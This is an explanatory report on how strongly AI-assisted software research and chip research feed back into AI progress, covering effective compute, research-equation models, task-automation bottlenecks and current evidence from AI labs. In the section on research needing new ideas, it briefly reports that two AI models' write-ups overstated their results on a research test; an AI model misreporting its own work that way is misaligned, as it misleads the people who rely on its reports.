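# The relative strength of hardware and software research feedback loops before full AI automation

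## What are the software and hardware research loops?

AI systems now do part of the research that improves AI systems, in both software and hardware. Software research covers algorithms, training methods and uses of data. Hardware research covers chip design and manufacturing. Progress in either field gives AI developers more useful computation, which they turn into more capable AI. That AI can then take on more of the research, so each field is part of a feedback loop.

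The relative strength of the two loops affects how fast AI improves and who controls that speed. A single company can run the software loop on chips it already owns, but the hardware loop depends on a supply chain that, according to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), spans the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands.

### Effective compute

Comparing a better algorithm with a better chip requires a common unit. The usual one is effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Physical computation is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. If the algorithms of 2025 get as much out of one FLOP as those of 2020 got out of ten, then one FLOP in 2025 counts as ten at the 2020 standard. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy is built around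 effective compute and introduced the Full Takeoff Model, a simulation of AI progress that includes both loops.

Davidson applies this to the largest training run, the biggest single computation that anyone uses to produce an AI model:

effective compute = software × FLOP/$ × dollars spent

The middle term is hardware price-performance, the amount of computation that a dollar buys. Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add. Suppose that over two years algorithms become four times as efficient, a dollar comes to buy twice as many FLOP, and the developer doubles its budget. Effective compute rises 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 times. In doublings, that is two from software, one from chips and one from money, four in all, or two a year. Software supplied half of the growth and chips a quarter. (The adding works for doublings and for continuously compounded rates. Ordinary yearly percentages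 compound instead: two gains of 50% make 125%, not 100%.)

This accounting defines a doubling of software as equal in value to a doubling of FLOP/$. But the gains from some algorithms depend on scale. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains at high levels of training compute and fairly small ones at low levels. Part of what this accounting counts as software progress may therefore have depended on chips and budgets growing at the same time.

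The software term also covers both cheaper ways to run existing models and new models that can do things no earlier model could, and there is no agreed way to convert between the two. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) raises the same problem with the standard growth models of AI research, which measure everything in units of efficiency.

### The two loops, step by step

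In the software research loop, AI systems help improve AI software, which gives a company more or better research labour for making the next improvement. This loop can run without new chips. For example, an AI company might use models that write code and run experiments to help find a training method that needs half as much computation for the same result. It could then use its existing chips to train a model that would previously have required twice as many. Other software improvements reduce the computation needed to run a finished model, so the company can run more copies of it. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, also counts fine-tuning after the main training run, AI-generated training data, and ways of letting a model compute for longer before it answers as software improvements.

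The hardware loop starts with the same AI models but mostly runs through other firms. Forethought's central example is the research staff at Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print circuits onto silicon. If AI helps these engineers develop a chip that does twice as much computation per dollar, factories still have to adopt the new technology and produce a stock of chips. AI developers then have to buy and install them before a larger training run can produce a better model for the chip engineers to use. The gain is also limited to the new chips, whereas a better algorithm can often run on existing ones.

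The two loops feed each other because both use the same AI. Better software produces AI that is more useful to chip engineers, and cheaper computation lets software researchers run more experiments and more AI assistants. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) describes this as a technological feedback loop across research fields, alongside an economic feedback loop in which higher output pays for more research. This interaction makes it hard to attribute progress to one loop or the other. If better algorithms produce an AI that then designs a better chip, the gain is counted as higher FLOP/$ even though it began in software.

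A weak hardware loop existed long before modern AI, because better chips ran better chip-design tools, and early mathematical models of self-improving machines dealt with this loop. In a 1985 toy model by Ray Solomonoff, recounted in Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), AI takes over the work behind Moore's law, the exponential growth in computing speed. Each doubling of speed halves the wait for the next, from two years to one to six months, so speed becomes infinite after four years. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) derived ordinary Moore's law from humans working at a steady pace, then replaced them with computers whose output rises with their own speed. Ray Kurzweil preferred a form that grows faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite. Biological Anchors, the Open Philanthropy forecast that preceded Davidson's,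 left out this feedback. It extrapolated past trends and assumed that FLOP/$ would double every 2.5 years, however much AI might contribute to chip research. In Davidson's model, hardware progress depends on research effort, some of which AI supplies.

### Chip research, chip production and spending

There are at least three ways to get more compute, and only one of them is hardware research. People often obscure this by using "compute" for everything to the right of the software term.

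Chip research makes each chip better for its price, while chip production builds more chips and more factories to make them. Forethought treats production as a separate loop, which in its full form has robots mine the raw materials and build and run the factories. It uses chip research to mean the cognitive work of improving chips without adding factories, all of which AI could in principle do without robots.

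A developer can also use a larger share of the chips that exist. Davidson splits the dollars in his formula into worldwide spending on AI computation and the fraction of that computation that goes to the largest training run. In his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, he estimated that this fraction had room to grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. The largest training run could therefore have grown a thousandfold without better chips or new factories. Most of the steep growth in training runs that people attribute to "hardware" could come from this source, but this growth runs out once one training run uses a large part of the world's chips.

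The "dollars" term, worldwide spending, is largely a stand-in for chip production, because Davidson estimated its growth from how fast industry can expand. He guessed that spending would double about every three years once investors and governments took AI seriously, based on semiconductor revenues, factory construction times, and the growth of munitions output in wartime.

How slow the hardware loop looks can depend on whether its definition includes production as well as research. Chan and colleagues define hardware advances as improvements in both the quality and the quantity of computing hardware. One of their two reasons for focusing on software is that hardware gains usually require manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. Much of that time is spent on production. Forethought notes that existing factories can often make a new chip design right away, whereas an improved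 ASML machine must first be built and installed. Chip research takes longer than software research to produce gains under either definition, but the difference is smaller when the time to build factories is excluded.

### The research equation

Each loop contains a step in which research effort becomes better technology. Most models describe that step with an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain the growth of productivity in whole economies. In Ord's notation it reads:

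dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

A is the level of the technology. For software it is the efficiency of algorithms, and for hardware it can be FLOP/$. The left side, dA/dt, is the rate at which A rises. L is research labour, from people or AI systems, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ represents the parallelisation penalty. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast, because some researchers duplicate each other's work and some have to wait for others to finish. Economists call this effect "stepping on toes".

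The parameter β measures how much harder ideas get to find as A grows. Dividing both sides by A gives the technology's growth rate, δ·L^λ·A^(−β). If β were 0, ideas would never get harder to find, and a team of fixed size could sustain exponential growth forever. If β is 1, every doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same team can achieve. The standard name for this rising difficulty is "fishing out", because the easiest ideas are found first.

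The ratio r = λ/β combines the two. For progress to continue at a steady rate, labour has to grow fast enough to offset the rising difficulty, and A then grows λ/β times as fast as L. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, therefore describe r, the "returns to research effort", as the growth rate of the output divided by the growth rate of the input. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.25, r is 2. If a field permanently doubles its research effort, its technology will eventually be two doublings ahead, or four times the level it would otherwise have reached.

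When the team doubles, the technology immediately starts to improve about 1.4 times as fast, but the full gain in its level takes time. A field with λ = 1 and β = 0.5 also has an r of 2, but doubling its team immediately doubles its rate of improvement. λ can therefore matter more than r in the first years of a research boom.

The value r = 1 has a special meaning under full automation, when AI can do every cognitive task in the research. Hold the stock of chips fixed and let A be the efficiency with which AI systems run. Algorithms twice as efficient then run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in step with A. Put that into the equation and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β), which is how Chan and colleagues reach their condition. If r is above 1, each doubling of the technology comes sooner than the one before. If r is below 1, each takes longer and the loop fades. (Ord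 uses the letter r for the exponent 1 + λ − β. That number passes 1 exactly when λ/β does, so the thresholds agree while the values do not.)

Some of the quantities in the equation are hard to measure. Erdil and colleagues point out that researchers often don't know the right measure of effort. A count of software researchers leaves out the growing amount of compute they use for experiments, and may miss ideas from neighbouring fields. Analysts usually infer efficiency from a model, so a different model gives a different history of A. FLOP/$ is easier to measure because chips have prices and specifications.

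The harder problem in estimating r for hardware is measuring the input. The best-known estimates use total research spending, which pays for equipment as well as people. AI can replace only the researchers' thinking, so an r based on total spending will overstate what AI could achieve without more equipment. Forethought therefore expects r for hardware to be lower when the input is cognitive work alone.

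### Why the period before full automation is different

The test of whether r exceeds 1 assumes that AI supplies all of the research labour, so it doesn't apply while people still do part of the work. Doubling AI efficiency then doubles the AI labour but not the human labour, so total effort less than doubles. If some tasks still need a person, such as judging which result to trust or working out why a batch of chips failed, extra AI labour on the other tasks helps less and less. Growth may therefore not accelerate even if r is above 1. It still can, but part of the acceleration has to come from AI taking over more tasks, or from companies hiring more people and buying more chips.

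AI can do any share of the research work, from almost none to all of it. In a 2023 explanation of Davidson's model, the blog Astral Codex Ten supposed that an early coding assistant did 1% of the work of creating a new AI, and that later systems might do 2%, 5% or 50%. The share can differ between software and hardware research. Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, because the work is entirely digital and AI companies can record their own employees doing it. Chip researchers work outside those companies, their tasks are more varied, and they pass on much of what they know through apprenticeship rather than in writing. Their experiments are also physical, which makes it harder to give an AI quick feedback on how well it did. These reasons for the forecast seem hard to dismiss, but they are not measurements.

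Models differ a good deal in how much AI automates software research relative to hardware research. The Full Takeoff Model uses a single setting for how much easier software and hardware research are to automate than the rest of the economy. In the 2026 simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Starting from the second assumption gives the software loop a large lead before the modeller chooses a value of r.

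## How do models turn partly automated research into faster progress?

Most models of partly automated research represent it as a long list of tasks, such as writing code, planning an experiment or checking a result. AI does a share x of the tasks and people do the rest. Economists developed this kind of model to study machines replacing workers, and Davidson adapted it for the Full Takeoff Model. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three equations of the same form, for software research, hardware research and the production of goods and services. The software and hardware equations convert the share of automated tasks into a multiple of research effort, which then replaces labour in the research equation.

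### The least and the most that automation can add

Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and ten equally demanding tasks, with ten people on each. AI takes over five of the tasks, and the researchers move to the other five, with 20 people on each. If AI also doubles the output of the tasks it took over, the whole laboratory does twice as much research. In general, people who used to cover the whole list now cover 1 − x of it, so each remaining task gets 1/(1 − x) times as much labour:

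minimum boost = 1/(1 − x)

This minimum assumes that AI keeps up with the people. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy builds this assumption into its definition of automation, counting a task as automated only when there is enough computation to replace everyone who was doing it.

AI can also do far more than keep up with human researchers, because developers may be able to run many more copies of it than there are researchers. How much the extra work helps depends on substitution, which is how well more work on one task can make up for less work on another. Writing more code can't fully make up for a shortage of good judgement, because somebody still has to decide which experiments are worth running, and more code doesn't help much with that.

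The model represents substitution with a number ρ (rho). Write r for the output of a single task. Total research effort is then a kind of average over all the tasks:

effort = (average of r^ρ)^(1/ρ)

With ρ = 1, this is the ordinary average of the task outputs, so a very large output on one task raises the total. As ρ falls, the smallest outputs count for more, until at minus infinity the smallest output alone determines the total. Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5.

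The upper limit comes from letting AI output on the automated tasks grow without end. Because ρ is negative, an infinite output raised to the power ρ is zero, so those tasks drop out of the average. What is left is the human share, 1 − x, where each task gets 1/(1 − x) times its original labour:

maximum boost = [(1 − x) × (1/(1 − x))^ρ]^(1/ρ) = 1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

At ρ = −0.5 the exponent is 3, so the maximum is the cube of the minimum. If half the tasks are automated, moving people to the other half doubles the effort, and unlimited AI labour can multiply it by a further factor of four, making it eight times the original. The table also gives the maximum for a stronger bottleneck, ρ = −1.

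| Share of tasks AI does | Minimum boost | Maximum at ρ = −0.5 | Maximum at ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.95 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 75% | 4 | 64 | 16 |
| 90% | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |

No amount of AI labour can overcome these limits while people still do some of the tasks. The limits rise only when AI takes over more of those tasks, and each task it takes over has a larger effect than the last because fewer human tasks remain.

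A modest difference in how much of each field is automated can therefore lead to a large difference in how fast they progress. If AI did 75% of the tasks in software research and 50% in hardware research, research effort would rise to between 4 and 64 times its former level in software and between 2 and 8 times in hardware.

These are multiples of effort, and progress speeds up by less. If the parallelisation penalty λ is 0.5, eight times the effort makes progress about 2.8 times as fast. Davidson also warns that the boost is the short-term gain from automating the tasks overnight. Unlike the simple formula, the simulation allows for the rising difficulty that slows research afterwards.

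### How strong are the bottlenecks?

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) uses the same kind of average to study research in any field. Benjamin Jones is not the Charles Jones who introduced the research equation. In his model, a laboratory spends a fixed budget on people or machines, depending on which does each task more cheaply. Progress then depends on the share of tasks AI can do, how productive it is at them, and the strength of bottlenecks, θ, which plays the same role as ρ.

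Jones calculates that very good AI achieves little if it does only a narrow set of tasks. He assumes a laboratory that spends a third of its budget on machines and other non-labour inputs, and sets θ at −1. If all those machines became infinitely productive while people kept their present tasks, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast. If AI could do only half of what the machines do, because the other half needs microscopes, buildings and the like, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

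Taking over human tasks changes the result much more. If infinitely productive machines also took over 25% of the tasks that people do, progress could be at most 4 times as fast, or 225 times as fast with 90%. A tenfold speed-up is out of reach until AI takes over about half of the human tasks, however good it is at them. Past that point, the rise in machine productivity needed for a tenfold speed-up shrinks as the share grows, from about a hundredfold with 60% of the human tasks automated to about tenfold with 80%.

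Jones's most direct evidence for θ = −1 is a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. The estimates were below zero in every field and near −1 in the median field. However, the study used differences among the people on a team, and AI may combine with people differently than people combine with each other. Jones also cites Amdahl's law in computer science, which has the same form. If half of a program's running time can't be shortened, making the other half instantaneous only doubles the program's speed. His more intuitive example is that a computer can run regressions in a minute that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly that much.

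Davidson describes the evidence behind his own ρ of −0.5 as only weakly relevant. Other modellers choose similar values, though they usually report an elasticity of substitution σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and economic growth from the research group Epoch AI, uses a σ of 0.61, or a ρ of about −0.64. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calibrated models of AI-driven growth put σ between 0.5 and 0.67, which corresponds to the range from ρ = −1 to ρ = −0.5 in the two right-hand columns of the table. These models draw on estimates of how capital substitutes for labour across whole economies, which are weak evidence about chip engineers or AI researchers, so their agreement is only limited support for these values.

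Uncertainty about ρ matters more as automation advances. Moving ρ from −1 to −0.5 raises the maximum by about a quarter at 20% automation, but tenfold at 90%.

The mix of tasks may matter as much as ρ when comparing software with hardware. Jones expects superintelligent AI to multiply progress enormously in areas such as software design, where nearly every task is cognitive, and much less where experiments make up a large share of the work. Chip research involves more of this physical work than software research does. Jones also relays the economist Bronwyn Hall's point that new tools can create new tasks for people. In particle physics, computers took over central parts of the work, yet people still do a high share of the important tasks. If AI research follows the same pattern, the human share will shrink more slowly than a fixed list of tasks would suggest.

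### From training compute to automated tasks

The formulas take x as given, so modeling the feedback loops also requires explaining why x rises. Davidson ties x to the size of the largest training run. In his best-guess scenario, AI can do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy once a training run reaches 10^32 FLOP of effective compute, measured relative to 2020 algorithms, and all of them at 10^36. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, his shorter account of the model, says he interpolates between those two points to get the requirement for any other share. He weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020.

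The gap between 20% and 100% is therefore a factor of 10,000, one of the least certain numbers in the model. Davidson thought any factor from 10 to 100,000,000 was plausible. One of his clues was the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models, where training compute grew about 300-fold. He guessed that two more steps of that size might be needed, which would make the gap about 100,000. Another clue, the link between brain size and IQ in humans, suggested a gap of about 100. Neither clue is closely related to the tasks in a research laboratory.

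Automating a task requires both a capable enough model and enough chips to run it. An AI that could do half of all cognitive work would automate very little if the world could run only one copy. Davidson found that a shortage of chips rarely delayed automation in his simulations. His assumptions implied that by the time a training run reached 10^36 FLOP, there would be enough computation to run about 10 trillion human-level AI workers, compared with tens of thousands of people working on advanced AI software. If much smaller training runs are enough to automate research, chips would be scarcer when automation arrives. Davidson thought that below 10^28 FLOP, there might be too few copies to speed up research much.

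The model gives both software and hardware research a head start through slightly lower training requirements. When AI can automate 20% of tasks in the economy, it may already have automated 40% of research tasks.

The two fields differ in how much of the work AI can ever do. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) starts with a simplified version in which ρ is zero and bottlenecks put no upper limit on output. In that version, software research effort is L^(1 − x) × C^x, where L is human labour and C is the effective compute that runs the AI workers. In hardware research, physical equipment does a fixed 30% of the tasks, so the exponents on L and C are only 70% as large.

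This version gives a rough estimate of when AI starts to contribute more than hiring to the growth of research effort. Davidson assumed that effective compute would grow at about 100% a year and human input to software research at 25%. AI's contribution to growth in software effort is x × 100%, which passes 25% when x reaches a quarter. For hardware research, he assumed that human input would grow at 17%. AI's contribution is 0.7 × x × 100%, which also passes human input when x is about a quarter. The thresholds are similar by coincidence, because equipment reduces AI's contribution to hardware research, but human input also grows more slowly there. Bottlenecks would raise both thresholds, and for software he suggested about 35% as more realistic.

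In the simulation, AI cut the time needed to go from 20% to 100% automation by a factor of about 2.5, from roughly 12 years to 5. Davidson noticed that a much simpler calculation gives the same answer. Suppose that automation would advance at a steady speed without AI's help, and that AI multiplies this speed by the minimum boost, 1/(1 − x), where x is the fraction of tasks automated. Going from 20% to 100% then takes 0.8²/2 = 0.32 units of time instead of 0.8, which is 2.5 times as fast. Most of the time saved is near the end, because AI multiplies the speed by only 1.25 at the start but by 10 when a tenth of the tasks remain.

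### More kinds of task, or cheaper work on the same tasks

In the Full Takeoff Model, better technology helps research in two ways. It allows larger training runs, which produce AIs that can do more research tasks, and it lets developers run more AI workers on the tasks already automated. Because effective compute drives both, the model doesn't show what would happen if one improved without the other.

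Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI separates capability from efficiency in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research it does on those tasks per unit of computation. If a model starts to write better code with the same computation, he counts that as efficiency because the AI could already do the task, although everyday usage might call it capability. He holds the number of researchers and the stock of chips fixed and asks whether better software alone can keep research accelerating.

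The example of a laboratory with 100 researchers and enough chips to run AI equivalent to another 100 shows why capability isn't enough. The figures below are calculated from Tadepalli's equations, using his central value for substitution, σ = 0.61.

| | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Chips run the equivalent of 100 researchers | 200 | 200 |
| Chips run the equivalent of 1,000 researchers | about 430 | about 1,100 |

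In the top row, the laboratory gains nothing when AI learns to do more tasks, because its total labour, equivalent to 200 workers, is already spread evenly at 50% automation. At 90%, the same chips have to cover nearly twice as many tasks, so each task gets less computation, and the laboratory does best by moving some people back to tasks that AI can do. Davidson's formula would give a minimum boost of ten at 90% automation, but this laboratory has not automated 90% of its tasks by his definition, because it lacks the chips to replace the people.

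In the left-hand column, a tenfold increase in efficiency only raises the laboratory's research capacity from 200 to about 430, because people still do half of the tasks. Even with unlimited efficiency, capacity would stop at about 590. Tadepalli's ceiling, L/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)), where α is the share automated, is the same as Davidson's maximum in different notation. Capacity reaches 1,100 only when both efficiency and the share automated increase.

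Similarly, Jones finds that when only the share of automated tasks changes, extending machines to every remaining task gives no gain if they are just barely worth their cost. Jones and Tonetti (2026), who model automation in the production of both goods and ideas, give a historical reason why automation usually helps anyway. They find that in the US economy the productivity of machines has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of workers doing comparable tasks, so a task's productivity grows faster once a machine does it.

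For acceleration to continue, Tadepalli requires both kinds of improvement to outrun the rising difficulty of research. Suppose that a 1% rise in the level of AI technology raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. With λ and β as in the research equation, the two conditions are:

efficiency: λη/β > 1

capability: λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

The first condition is the usual one that r exceeds 1, applied here to the efficiency of running AI. The second is that the ceiling set by human tasks rises fast enough. If both hold, research can keep accelerating even though people always do some of the tasks, because their share only has to shrink quickly enough.

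Tadepalli estimates the efficiency ratio at 1.07 and the capability ratio at 3.45. For efficiency, he divides the growth rate of AI efficiency (0.92 a year) by that of research labour at AI companies (0.86 a year), both continuously compounded. For capability, he uses the length of the longest tasks that AI can complete half of the time, as measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Since 2023 that length has doubled about every 131 days, and he attributes 46% of its growth to software. Under his assumptions about how research work divides into long and short tasks, each doubling in task length lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work.

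That last step is a big extrapolation. It assumes that length alone decides whether AI can do a task, and that the 96 tasks in METR's tests have the same spread of lengths as the tasks in AI research. The efficiency estimate is also uncertain, because published rates differ more than tenfold. When Tadepalli varied his inputs across their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 trials. He says this figure is not the probability that software progress will keep accelerating. Efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of trials, and that ranking is more robust than the 49%. His model also leaves out the computation that experiments need, which could slow research further.

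Davidson and Tadepalli seem to disagree about whether chips limit the number of AI workers because they ask different questions. Davidson asks whether there will be enough computation to replace the people doing a task, and finds plenty if training runs are very large. Tadepalli asks whether the supply of AI labour can keep growing fast enough through better software, with no new chips.

More or better chips would ease the limit that Tadepalli finds most likely to bind. In his equations, AI labour is the physical stock of computation multiplied by software efficiency, so doubling the chips adds as much AI labour as doubling efficiency. He holds chips fixed because he expects the software loop to run too fast for new hardware to matter. Over a longer period, hardware research could supply the AI labour that software efficiency does not provide.

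## How much of each kind of research does AI do now?

AI does a larger part of software research than of chip research, but it is hard to say how much larger because the available evidence measures different things. Some of it measures how much of the work AI does, some measures how fast people work with AI, and a little measures whether the technology is improving faster. A result can be high on one measure and low on another. For example, if researchers spend most of their week waiting for experiments to finish, AI could write all of their code and shorten their projects only slightly.

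### The share of software research

AI has taken over more of coding than of any other part of AI research. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) that the vast majority of people he met at leading AI companies coded entirely through AI systems, and that they increasingly had AI write the tests and check the code too. This is his impression rather than a count.

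Early in 2026, Google's parent company reported that AI generated 50% of its new code, a figure cited in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026). According to the news site Decrypt, Google found that by October AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the AI or contribute to the work.

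These figures imply very different values of x, the share of tasks that AI does in the models of partial automation. For coding alone, x is above 50% if measured by the share of code that AI wrote, which would make the work at least twice as fast by the minimum-boost formula. If only the changes that AI made without human help count, x is about 12% and the minimum boost is about 1.14. This second measure is closer to Davidson's definition, because he counts a task as automated only when AI can replace everyone who was doing it.

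OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's research staff use agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. Before June 2026, the agents' total running time was below the staff's total working time. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI computation a day at the prices outside customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000.

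If an hour of agent time were worth an hour of human time, agents would be doing about three quarters of the work, and the minimum boost would be about 4. OpenAI doesn't claim anything close to that for its research as a whole. Several agents may attempt the same task, people may discard much of the agents' output, and cheap agents also get jobs that nobody would have bothered to do by hand. The figure shows that usage grew very fast over one summer, but it's a poor estimate of x.

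OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work. In January most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. That fraction may understate how much agents help researchers with planning, since a decision about which experiment to run takes far fewer words than the code to run it. But OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Over the previous six months, people also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

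The categories in that analysis come from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after the database that economists use to break American jobs into tasks. The paper lists more than sixty tasks in AI research and rates how far AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. At 2, AI speeds up parts of the task while a person mostly leads the work. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises and approves the result. Epoch calls the ratings quite subjective and does not combine them into an overall share of research that AI automates. Averaging them wouldn't give that share, because the tasks take different amounts of time and a 4 does not mean twice as much automation as a 2.

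### Research that needs new ideas

AI does much worse when it has to find a new method by itself. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which models tried to match a recent human invention they had not seen, a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The models ran experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing and could use any technique that worked as well. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of invention.

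Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions on which the original researchers had not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results. Both tests fit the view in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that agents now make progress where success is easy to verify, but that such tasks are only a narrow part of AI research.

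One method and two research questions are a small sample. Both tests also had AI work alone, while in a real laboratory a person can choose the idea and leave AI to build it. The tests are therefore better evidence of which tasks people still have to do than of how much AI contributes when people do them. A 2025 experiment cited in Chan and Padarath's paper provides some evidence on the other side. In it, AI predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. Choosing between two finished proposals is much easier than writing a good one, but it is part of what people mean by research judgement.

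### How much faster software researchers work

The largest reported speed-ups come from surveys. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 a year later. METR gives reasons to doubt estimates this large. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, probably because they had in mind past findings on the gap between perceived and actual productivity. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, although they thought the tools had made them about 20% faster. The 19% is out of date because the models of late 2026 are far better, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust people's reports of their own speed.

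A more recent experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids that problem by measuring results. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Fable 5 or an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program for fine-tuning a model. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

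Both groups had AI, so the 1.8 measures the gain from switching to the newer model. The gain over working with no AI could be larger. But AI should do well on this task, since the participants could check at once whether the program ran faster. Speeding up such a program counts as software progress in the sense used for effective compute, but it's a small part of a laboratory's yearly work. METR also presents this as a pilot of the method, so the exact number deserves little weight.

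OpenAI's data on its researchers point in the same direction. Experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026 and in August reached the highest level since the company began tracking them in January 2025. OpenAI's chip supply also grew a great deal over the same period, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents. Researchers asked fewer questions in one of the main channels for getting technical support from other teams. Attendance fell at several teams' help sessions for failing experiments, and one team has stopped holding them to work on other improvements. These changes are plausible signs of faster work, but none gives a speedup multiple that a modeller could use.

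*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models are improving and that the improvement is becoming harder to measure. A test that was hard enough a year ago may no longer distinguish between the best models, and its replacement needs longer tasks, which take longer to build and to try out on people.

### Whether software progress has accelerated

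Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research, although AI was automating some components. According to Decrypt, Google's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computation and investment by the organisation.

Less than two months later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a different impression. In an interview reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026), he described recursive self-improvement as a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities. Here the phrase means that AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

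The two statements can both be true. In the research equation, progress slows as the technology improves unless research effort rises to compensate. Suppose algorithms become four times as efficient while AI doubles total research effort. With the earlier example values of 0.5 for the parallelisation penalty λ and 0.25 for the difficulty parameter β, the extra effort multiplies the pace of progress by about 1.4 and the greater difficulty multiplies it by about 0.7, so the pace doesn't change. AI would have been a major factor in that period's gains, because progress would have slowed by almost a third without it, but the index would still have shown a straight line.

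Something may also have changed in the weeks between the two statements, or Kavukcuoglu may have been generous about his company's tools. Google's October finding is the better evidence because it rests on a measured trend. Faster releases, also credited to self-improvement in the interview, are a poor substitute for such a trend, since a company can release more models without making each one a larger advance. Even the index is a limited measure of software progress, because it tracks what the models can do, which depends on chips and budgets as well as algorithms.

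OpenAI is more positive about its own pace. It says its findings fit a broad internal impression that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but warns that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as its counts of code and experiments. As agents take over some tasks, it expects the least automatable ones to take more of researchers' time, and computation may become a tighter limit. OpenAI, which has an interest in appearing to be ahead, is making the bottleneck argument from the task models. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, describes the same split among outside observers. Some see AI's growing role in these companies as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

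A real speed-up could also be too small to detect. Published estimates of how fast algorithms improve differ by far more than the factor of 1.4 in the example above, so it could take years of data to distinguish a change of that size from noise.

### Chip design

Part of chip research is a lot like software research. Designers describe a circuit in a programming language, simulate it to check that it works as intended, and then use other programs to arrange its components on the silicon. All of this happens on computers, and AI has helped with some of it since before any programmers used AI to write most of their code.

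The best-known example is AlphaChip, a Google system that decides where to place a chip's large blocks. It learns by trial and error, receiving a score for each layout. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues reported in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021) that it could produce layouts in under six hours that matched or beat those of human engineers. Google has used it in several generations of its AI chips, called TPUs. In 2024 the company said that AlphaChip had laid out 25 blocks of its Trillium chip, with wiring 6.2% shorter than in human experts' layouts.

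Other researchers dispute how good the method is. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, tried to reproduce it and found that older optimisation methods and commercial software often did better. AlphaChip's developers replied that this comparison had left out the system's training on earlier chips and had given it much less computation. The dispute is mostly about whether AlphaChip beats other software, and a computer does the placement either way. AlphaChip's effect on hardware progress is modest, because shorter wires save some power and time, but 6% less wiring gives much less than 6% more computation per dollar.

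AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that proposes changes to programs and tests them, has improved both hardware and software. The company reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit, and that Google had put the simplified circuit into an upcoming TPU. It also reported that AlphaEvolve had made an important piece of Gemini's training software 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. In both cases, AI improved one part of a large system that people had designed.

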